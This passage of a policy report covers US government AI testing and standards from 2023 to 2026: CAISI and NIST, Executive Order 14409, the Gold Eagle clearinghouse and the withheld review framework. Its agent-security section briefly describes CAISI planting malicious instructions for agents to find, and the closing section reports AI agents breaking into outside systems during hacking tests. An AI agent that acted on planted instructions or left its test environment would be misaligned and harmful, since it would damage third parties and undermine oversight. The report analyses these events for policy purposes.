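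Critics doubt that the tests change much. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that American vetting "has little influence over real outcomes", and that the administration had been able to sideline the centre. In April 2026 the White House dropped Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director (also covered in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Chris Fall had the job by the time of the May agreements. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued more broadly that cuts to agencies and contradictory impulses on regulation had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

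Transformer is right that CAISI cannot stop releases, but its claim is too strong when applied to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their products because of what government testers found.

The evidence only partly supports Carvao's charge that the government had turned away from long-term risk. The Action Plan included research on understanding and controlling models. AISI's two published evaluations had not covered discrimination or effects on jobs, so in those areas the renaming removed an ambition more than a working programme. The change is clearer in the treatment of political bias. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The Action Plan did not call for CAISI to publish similar studies of slant towards any American party or company.

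He had a stronger case on public accountability. AISI had published detailed results for two American models. NIST's list shows no later report devoted to an American model, although CAISI had done dozens of evaluations. Companies can fairly expect to keep details of unreleased products secret, and a detailed report on a successful attack could help criminals. Neither reason explains why CAISI could not publish overall scores for models already on sale, as AISI did.

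In June 2026 even CAISI's reports on Chinese models seemed to be at risk. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that open findings help researchers and that the DeepSeek reports help businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

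Any complete pause was short. On 23 July CAISI and the UK institute published a joint assessment of another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, a week after its release. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks attacking the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its choice on the target. The American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

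The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures show what the models could do without them. The versions on sale are more restricted. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the assessment did not name the American models it compared with K3. A hospital's security manager could learn from the assessment how dangerous K3 was and that some American models were considerably more capable, but not which ones.

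## Standards and guidance written with industry, 2023 to 2026

NIST writes guidance to help organizations such as hospitals decide which AI tools to buy, how to check them and when to switch them off. CAISI's published results leave those decisions open. Companies that make and sell AI contribute a good deal to the guidance, which is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

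The best known of these documents, the AI Risk Management Framework, came out in January 2023, six months before the first White House commitments. NIST wrote it for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) lists 72 items under these functions.

Lakeside, the fictional electricity company, could apply the framework to the tool that drafts switching instructions for its control room. It starts with governing, which continues throughout the process. Lakeside makes a manager responsible for the tool, decides who may turn it off and writes down which laws apply. Staff map the risks by describing where the tool will run and whom a mistake could hurt, such as a repair crew working on a line they believe is switched off.

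To measure the risks, staff replay 200 past faults and compare the tool's drafts with what experienced controllers would do. Suppose six of the drafts (3%) are dangerous. Five of those six come from the 20 faults that happened in ice storms, so the rate is 25% in ice storms and about 0.6% for the other 180 faults. To manage these risks, Lakeside might ban the tool during ice storms, have a controller approve every instruction at other times, and stop using it altogether if the error rate rises.

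The framework sets no numerical limit on dangerous drafts. That is reasonable in a document that has to serve both power grids and shopping websites, but it means two utilities can follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

On 26 July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI to the framework. A profile applies the framework to one technology or industry. It was one of five publications that day, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), and it came out on the 270-day deadline in Biden's order. The profile covers twelve risks that generative models create or make worse. One is confabulation, in which a model confidently states something false. For example, Lakeside's tool might tell a controller to open a switch that does not exist.

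Some large companies use the framework. Victor Peng, then president of the chip company AMD, said in a statement published by NIST that AMD had based its responsible AI strategy on it. NIST has since begun to extend the framework to essential services. In April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, NIST published a concept note for a profile covering energy, water and transport operators.

The deletions that the AI Action Plan ordered in July 2025 would remove an instruction from the framework as well as changing its vocabulary. The instruction, in the govern function, asks organisations to prioritise diversity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risks. The change has been slow. NIST (2026) listed a revised framework as future work in a March briefing for its outside advisers, and its web page for *AI RMF 1.0* has a notice that a new version is in progress. Saxton was still working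 from version 1.0 in November.

### How NIST drafts a document

NIST often begins with a request for information, a public notice inviting anyone to answer a set of questions. Staff then publish a draft, usually take comments for a month or two, and revise it. Some documents go through a second draft. The final text normally stays a NIST publication, but a private standards body can turn it into a voluntary consensus standard.

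In March 2025 NIST began testing a quicker way to develop AI standards, which it calls "zero drafts". NIST writes a nearly complete draft with public input and gives it to a standards committee, which would usually write its own text. According to slides by Dunietz of NIST, the agency chooses a topic, publishes an outline, publishes a full draft, and then submits it to a standards body through the normal process. NIST offered four topics and went ahead with two, testing AI systems and documenting datasets and models.

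The documentation draft has gone further through these steps. It is meant to help developers describe a model or its training data consistently, so that buyers can compare products. In September 2025 NIST published an outline and asked for comments. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted clearer advice on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. A system includes the software, data and people around a model, where many failures start.

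The full draft followed in July 2026, and its title shows how the project had changed since the outline:

| Version | Title |
|---|---|
| Outline, September 2025 | NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets and AI Models* (2025) |
| Full draft, July 2026 | *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* |

"Standard" became "guidance and templates", and the new title limited the subject to documents for the public. The second change matters to Lakeside because a company may tell a paying customer things it would never put on its website. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), the draft offers templates for datasets and models, so that part of the scope did not change, despite the Center's request. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST plans to revise the text again before it goes to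 a standards body.

The quicker route is still slow compared with the pace of AI development. NIST took sixteen months to go from announcing the project to producing a full draft, and the formal process that the draft is supposed to shorten had not yet started.

Another document that stalled was AISI's guidance to help developers manage the risk of their models being misused, for example to build weapons or attack computer networks. AISI published the first draft in July 2024, and more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out in the last days of the Biden administration. NIST listed the improvements it had made in response to the comments, starting with a new appendix on evaluating models.

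The second comment period closed on 15 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, which recorded no final version. A year later, NIST's briefing for its advisers covered the next three documents in the same numbered series but not the misuse risk guidelines.

### The consortium

Much of this work also runs through the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST announced in November 2023 and launched the following February. Its more than 280 members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, along with nonprofits and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

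To join, an organisation sends a letter of interest and offers expertise, products, data or models. NIST screens the applicant, and the two normally sign a cooperative research agreement of the kind described earlier. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agreement must name every employee who takes part, even informally. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals may not.

In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. Its goals now include wider adoption of AI and promoting American systems, and FedScoop saw a continuing "trend away from safety". Six task groups do the work:

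- drafting standards for testing AI systems;
- building tools to assess the risks and effects of AI;
- finding gaps in the science of evaluation;
- reducing the weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis;
- writing templates for documentation;
- sharing methods for measuring chemical and biological risks.

FedScoop is right about the stated goals, but the list of groups is more mixed. NIST is restarting the chemical and biological group from the old consortium. The intelligence group works with IARPA, the government's intelligence research agency. It will look for solutions to misinformation, one of the subjects the Action Plan told NIST to remove from its framework.

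The consortium's results are harder to identify. NIST named no finished document by the consortium when it announced the new name. It expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that little had happened for some time. NIST was still accepting letters of interest that autumn, and its application page by then described the goal as a measurement science for "super intelligence".

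The amended agreement also limits what members can say about the consortium. It gives them a fixed statement about their role and bars other public statements, though they may share NIST's announcements. A member that wants to publish anything else, such as an opinion article, must send NIST the draft for clearance. The fixed statement stops companies from using membership to advertise a product as government-approved, but a nonprofit would need NIST's permission to criticize a task group in a newspaper.

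### Guidance on testing and the platform of July 2026

Two testers can give the same model very different scores, as AISI's results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed. In early 2026 CAISI published draft practices for automated benchmark tests in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until 31 March. Two companion publications cover statistics and the monitoring of models after release.

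Researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft concentrates on what models can do, and said it should treat reliability as an equal objective. A model that solves eight problems in ten may solve the same eight every time, or may succeed unpredictably on all ten. A hospital could work around the first model because its failures are predictable. The Princeton group also noted that NIST's own framework treats validity and reliability as the base for every other quality of a trustworthy system.

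In August NIST published a draft method for organisations that want to design their own tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation sets its objectives, then builds a series of "events", somewhat like those in a decathlon, to produce data on the qualities it cares about. For Lakeside, one event could be a simulated ice storm.

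On 24 November the testing centre, by then called CAISSI, asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A simple study would give two similar groups the same laboratory task and let only one use the model. If 30% of the group with the model succeeded and 20% of the group without it did, the uplift would be ten percentage points. AISI's 2024 multiple-choice biology questions could not provide this kind of evidence.

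In July 2026 NIST also began running tests for others through its new AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Developers submit models, and NIST scores them on data kept from the developers and the public. Other organisations supply the data and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. NIST publishes the scores on a leaderboard and protects participants' submissions as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that is not secret.

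The platform started with three tests and the results of one model, according to NIST's road map (2026). The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds. The first tests measure how well models do useful work, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the programme as focused on safety. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns against assuming that a model will do as well on new data, and says that a score is not an endorsement.

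### Security and identity for AI agents

An AI agent can send emails, move files and buy things, which makes its mistakes more harmful than a chatbot's. In early 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure agents and received about 400 submissions. In February it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the law firm Pillsbury saw as a sign of growing federal interest in how agents work together, prove their identity and stay secure.

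Letting an AI agent use a person's login creates practical problems. Suppose a Lakeside engineer gives an agent her password so that it can order spare parts. The company's records will show her name on everything the agent does, and the agent can use all of her permissions, including any that operate the grid. If an attacker hijacks the agent, investigators may not be able to tell its actions from hers. A better system would give the agent its own identity and permission only to order parts.

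NIST began its work on agent identity with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and used the comments on it to choose topics for a post that August. In the post, NIST argued that many of the problems had existed in identity systems for decades and that solutions should start from existing standards. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

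CAISI's own experiments helped show what the guidance has to address. Its staff built a copy of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and hid malicious instructions for AI agents to find. They later built a system that keeps changing its attacks and developing the most effective ones. CAISI concluded that standard security tests often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt in the same way.

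In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with "rogue" AI agents, from preparation to reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit the damage, with comments due by 18 December.

NIST has not settled who should do what after an incident. More than 400 people discussed this at a workshop in May, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the duties of developers, business customers and users among the subjects that need more work. Until someone settles those duties, Lakeside and Northfield could each expect the other to report a failure.

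### How voluntary guidance gains force

Lakeside could write NIST's generative AI profile into its purchase contract, and Northfield would then have to meet whatever terms the contract took from the profile. An insurer could also ask about the framework before covering blackouts caused by AI. NIST planned to help agencies use the framework to carry out White House instructions on AI, according to slides by Schlenoff. An agency that uses the framework may well expect its suppliers to use it too.

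The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, thinks that NIST's voluntary draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. After a breach, a customer's lawyer would ask why the company had skipped a precaution that NIST recommended, and a jury might not accept the defense that the guidance was voluntary.

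AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* lists Texas among the states that offer companies some legal protection for following the framework. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability for a violation it finds through internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The act refers to the profile's most recent version, so if NIST rewrites the profile, the requirements for the defence will change without a vote in the state legislature.

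### Who takes part

Anyone can comment on a draft by email, but reading it takes staff time. Between August and early December 2026, NIST had at least four AI drafts open for comment, on documentation, test design, attacks on agents, and uplift. Google can assign a specialist to each, but a rural water utility with one computer engineer probably cannot spare that person for any of them.

The zero drafts are partly an attempt to fix this. NIST expects templates to help organisations with few resources, and invites others to hold listening sessions and pass on what they hear, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. But a private standards body will make the final decisions on these drafts, and taking part in that stage can mean paying fees and sending staff to meetings for years.

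The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, reported that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations" in the second draft of its guidance on misuse. This supports the charge that companies write their own rules, but it doesn't prove that industry captured NIST, since an interested party can give good advice and other groups also commented. Still, the companies that would have to follow the guidance helped decide how demanding it should be.

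NIST defends industry's role by saying that standards have to meet their users' needs and that it lacks the knowledge to write them alone. It presents the zero drafts as a way to involve more of those users sooner. The 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 support the point about knowledge, because testers who had not noticed the early version's trouble with tools would have mistaken it for a lack of ability. But developers' experience is much less relevant to how much risk a town should accept from its power company's software, and their financial interest is strongest on that question.

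Since 2025, though, the White House has influenced this guidance more visibly than any company has. It ordered the deletions from the risk framework, and its Action Plan led to the consortium's new goals. The misuse guidance, whose recommendations were the most demanding for frontier developers, was five days into its second comment period when the administration changed, and it appears to have stalled once that period closed.

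## The executive order of June 2026 and the classified test for hacking ability

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos, because attackers might use its coding ability against critical infrastructure, according to Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk*. The Trump administration had opposed rules for AI developers, and under CAISI's testing agreements each company still decided when to release its models. That approach became harder to defend after Anthropic judged its own model too dangerous for general sale.

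By late April, White House officials were describing early plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites a New York Times report that some officials wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

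An order seemed close in May, but the White House dropped the draft on 21 May. Accounts conflict on whether the draft's 90-day review was mandatory, as Tech Jacks Solutions wrote, relying on other outlets' reporting, or voluntary, as Traders Union wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted 14 days. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing CBS News and Axios, also reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied Trump directly before the draft was pulled. The White House had not confirmed this, so its reasons for dropping the draft are uncertain.

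Work on the order continued. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the records that the government later refused to release include a draft dated 24 May, with discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and Justice Department lawyers about legal authority. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

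### The test and the threshold

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, they also had to design a voluntary framework with developers for sharing such models early. The Commerce Department (through NIST), the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser have only consulting roles. Section 3 does not mention CAISI, although Biden's 2024 memorandum had made its predecessor the companies' main contact for testing.

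Biden's 2023 order used a threshold based on computing power, so it would not have covered Northfield's smaller model, however well the model could hack. The 2026 order would cover the same model if it did well enough on the classified test, though Northfield could not know the result until the model was ready to be tested. Because the test measures only hacking ability, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at attacking computers.

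The NSA's director makes the central decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others, though the wording leaves some doubt about what that decision is. The order directs the three agencies to "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, designating particular models, or both. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model is covered, without naming an agency. On any reading, the NSA has more say than anyone else.

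A developer with a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, organisations that receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Some news reports shorten this to 30 days before release. The developer can also work with the government to choose the partners. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that offered five days would still be within the order's terms.

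Section 3 sets no consequence for a worrying result and states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If the system works as written, designation gives defenders a head start, and the developer still chooses the release date.

### A timeline for an imaginary model

Suppose Northfield plans to release a model on 1 April 2027 and decides to take part. The dates below are invented. Little of the schedule comes from the order, as the right-hand column shows.

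| Date in 2027 | Step | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Northfield asks whether its unfinished model is covered | Developers can ask, but need not |
| 25 January | The government runs the classified test and designates the model | No time limit for an answer |
| 1 February | Northfield gives agencies access, under rules on secrecy and security | Access for up to 30 days |
| 15 February | Northfield and the government agree on twelve trusted partners | A joint choice, with no criteria |
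| 3 March | The partners receive the model | The 30 days end by this date |
| 1 April | Northfield releases the model to the public | Nothing |

The government probably needs some access in January to run the test, before the 30 days start. The order does not explain how that earlier access works.

Lakeside, the fictional electricity company, is one of the twelve partners. It has 29 days to use the model on its own systems before everyone else can. If the model finds eight flaws in the software that controls its grid, and the supplier can fix only six by the end of March, Lakeside will start April with two known flaws unfixed. It might disconnect the affected equipment or ask Northfield to wait, though Northfield could refuse.

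The order also directs CISA, in Section 2, to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Access is only part of their problem, since a hospital with one computer technician may find more flaws in a day than that person can repair in a month.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2(d) of the order deals with the large number of software flaws. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real, and help decide which to fix first and how to distribute the fixes.

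Suppose Northfield and a rival both scan a free software library that thousands of companies build into their products. Each reports 300 flaws to the library's two volunteer maintainers, and 200 of the flaws appear on both lists. The volunteers receive 600 reports about 400 flaws, and some are false alarms. A clearinghouse could divide the scanning between the two companies, remove the duplicates, test the rest and ask the volunteers to start with the ten flaws that would let an attacker into a power station.

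The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA, and open-source software providers take part. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* reported that Anthropic agreed to join just after a dispute with the administration over export controls.

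According to CyberScoop, the White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of flaws and ranking them. It was also coordinating "scanning verifications", according to Inside Privacy. These are the administration's descriptions of its own activity, so they are weak evidence that anyone has fixed a flaw sooner because of Gold Eagle.

Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not specified which agency would run the initiative day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes.

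CISA already had a channel for some of this. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which has partnered with companies since 2021, published a playbook in January 2025 on how AI developers and users could voluntarily report attacks and weaknesses involving AI systems. That July, the AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by DHS, to pass warnings about AI threats to operators of critical infrastructure. Both deal mainly with threats to or from AI systems, while Gold Eagle covers flaws in any software, many of which AI now finds. An attack on Northfield's model would fit the playbook, and a flaw that the model found in a water pump would fit Gold Eagle. A flaw in the software that runs the model could fit either, so Northfield would need to know where to report it.

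Companies also have reasons not to report flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that banks that report flaws to Gold Eagle could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. If thieves later used one, the bank's own report would show when it knew about the flaw. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is also part of the Treasury. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concluded that the clearinghouse's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share.

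The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised two more problems. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, and collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. A foreign intelligence service, for example, would value a list of unfixed flaws in American infrastructure.

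Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. Even that would be a big help to the two volunteers with 600 reports.

### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the government had not disclosed what it would measure or how it would report results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems.

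Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented the final version to companies on 4 August. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) also lists Microsoft among the companies present, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) lists Nvidia. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, also lists Meta as a participant.

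The White House did not let even these companies scan or photograph the document, so they were relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people at the briefings who spoke to Axios for its August *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly.
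- It excludes open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30-day review, models stay in high-security environments, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

One person told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. The classified test may be more precise, but the agencies only have to share its threshold "as appropriate". That is tolerable for OpenAI, whose chief executive discussed the tests at the White House in late July. If nobody had invited Northfield to the briefing, it would not know whether its model was covered or whom to ask. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried such companies might stay out because they knew too little about the process.

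Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. That makes the results more relevant, since a near-final version should have fewer faults like those AISI's testers had to work around in OpenAI's o1. But a company that learns of a problem late has less time to fix it and may already have announced a launch date.

Leaving out open models is harder to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall an open model, so testing it before release matters more than it does for a closed one. A lobbyist quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese open models Kimi K3 and Qwen. He is right, because a voluntary American process cannot reach developers in China, but the same argument does not apply to open models from American companies.

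The administration may have feared that reviews would slow those companies in their competition with China. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who favours open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before the briefing, though that alone does not show that he won the exemption. The exemption may not last, as *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the reviews to open-weight models.

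The final version also had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that their models cause before release. If Northfield's unreleased model escaped from a test and damaged another company's network, the framework would not require Northfield to tell the public.

### Attempts to get the framework published

The White House decided not to publish the framework, although officials told companies that they would hold a public event to promote it. In early September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and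 whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, requested the document under FOIA on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's complaint that the administration had disclosed neither the framework's contents nor its legal basis. The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that it had blacked out nearly everything. The two sides then reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request.

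On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite the September agreement. The refusal came with an index of the records, as the law requires in such cases, and Bot Mutiny summarised it:

| Records withheld | Date | Pages |
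|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 |

In the messages, the government told developers which partners it had cleared to receive a covered model before release, which is good evidence that part of the system is in use. The earliest message went out five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners while still writing the rules. The index does not identify the models or show whether any developer gave the government the full 30 days.

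The government said it withheld the names because the partners came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. In the joint choice of partners, a developer apparently submits a list of its customers and officials clear some or all of them. If so, Lakeside's chances of early access might depend on whether it already buys from Northfield.

The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part in the system (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

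### The Federation of American Scientists' objections

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, published a more detailed criticism of the order's design, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. Liu reads the order as giving the NSA's director authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it, which would leave no outside experts able to catch a mistake.

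If the NSA's test contained many attacks on office networks but few on the controllers that open valves and switches, a model that is unusually good with controllers could score below the threshold, and Lakeside would never get its head start. A test that was too easy would send ordinary models through a review they did not need. In either case, the agency that judged the model would be checking its own work. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro had already shown how much the choice of tasks can matter.

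The NSA also has its own interest in models that are good at hacking, because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA's interest in using these models is a reason for someone else to check its tests, though it does not mean the NSA would misjudge them.

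Liu proposes that the Pentagon use assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which are laboratories that private organisations run for the government. Her candidates include MITRE's national security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services that independent assessors have checked.

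These centres would be independent of developers, but much less independent of the NSA. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, sponsors them, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They could catch technical errors, which is Liu's main concern, but would be a weaker check on a decision in which the Pentagon had a strong interest. She accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Time may be a bigger problem than money, because the whole review can last at most 30 days.

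Liu also objects that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether an organisation deserves the title. She wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. These might include running a system that many people depend on, being able to keep the model secure, and having staff who can repair the flaws it finds. Lakeside could then tell whether it qualified and object if a similar utility was chosen ahead of it. The clue about customer lists strengthens Liu's case, because a company's customers are not necessarily the organisations whose failure would do the most harm.

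### Secrecy and the voluntary design

There are sound reasons to keep the test itself secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train a model on them, or train it to fail them. Hackers could also learn which methods the NSA knows about. There is also a case for keeping the partners secret, because a thief could use a published list to find out which companies held a powerful model that was not yet on sale.

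None of these reasons obviously applies to the seven-page framework. The government could publish a company's right to ask for a decision, the length of the review and the office to contact without revealing any test questions. The order classifies the test but not the framework. Asked about this in August, a White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily broadcast details "just because things are unclassified".

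By October the government was relying partly on a FOIA exemption for classified national security information, and it warned in a letter of "grave damage" if the material became public. It may have classified the framework after the official spoke, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The government also relied on an exemption for communications within the government, which looks weak for a document that officials had shown to several companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on either claim in the documents it reviewed in early November.

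Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy also favours large companies that have read the rules over competitors that have not. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian body to oversee the technology.

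The voluntary design has several advantages. The president could start it without waiting for Congress. A developer that cooperates willingly can tell testers things that a law might not require, such as which safeguards its own staff distrust. Defenders benefit even if only some developers take part, because each model shared early lets them find flaws before attackers do.

The Congressional Research Service said in July that the review could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, if the definition was too narrow or if the time was too short. Companies that take part may also face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, so developers with something to hide have the most reason to decline.

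Critics dispute how free that choice is in practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Allen went further, claiming that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. The order's text does not give the executive branch that power, and the leaked details do not mention a veto.

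But the ban on licensing applies only to what section 3 authorises, and the government has other powers over developers. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking ability. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". Northfield would be free to decline the review, but its lawyers would probably bring up the Anthropic suspension first.

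## The White House accord of September 2026

The NSA's classified test measures how well a model could hack for someone who wanted it to. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed a different problem: their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. On 29 September, six companies responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), a one-page set of promises.

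### The break-ins

Tests of hacking ability reward a model for getting into a computer, so developers try to run them in closed environments. If Northfield told an agent to find a hidden file on a practice network but left a route to the internet open, the agent might look for the answer on a stranger's server, and the owner would have no warning.

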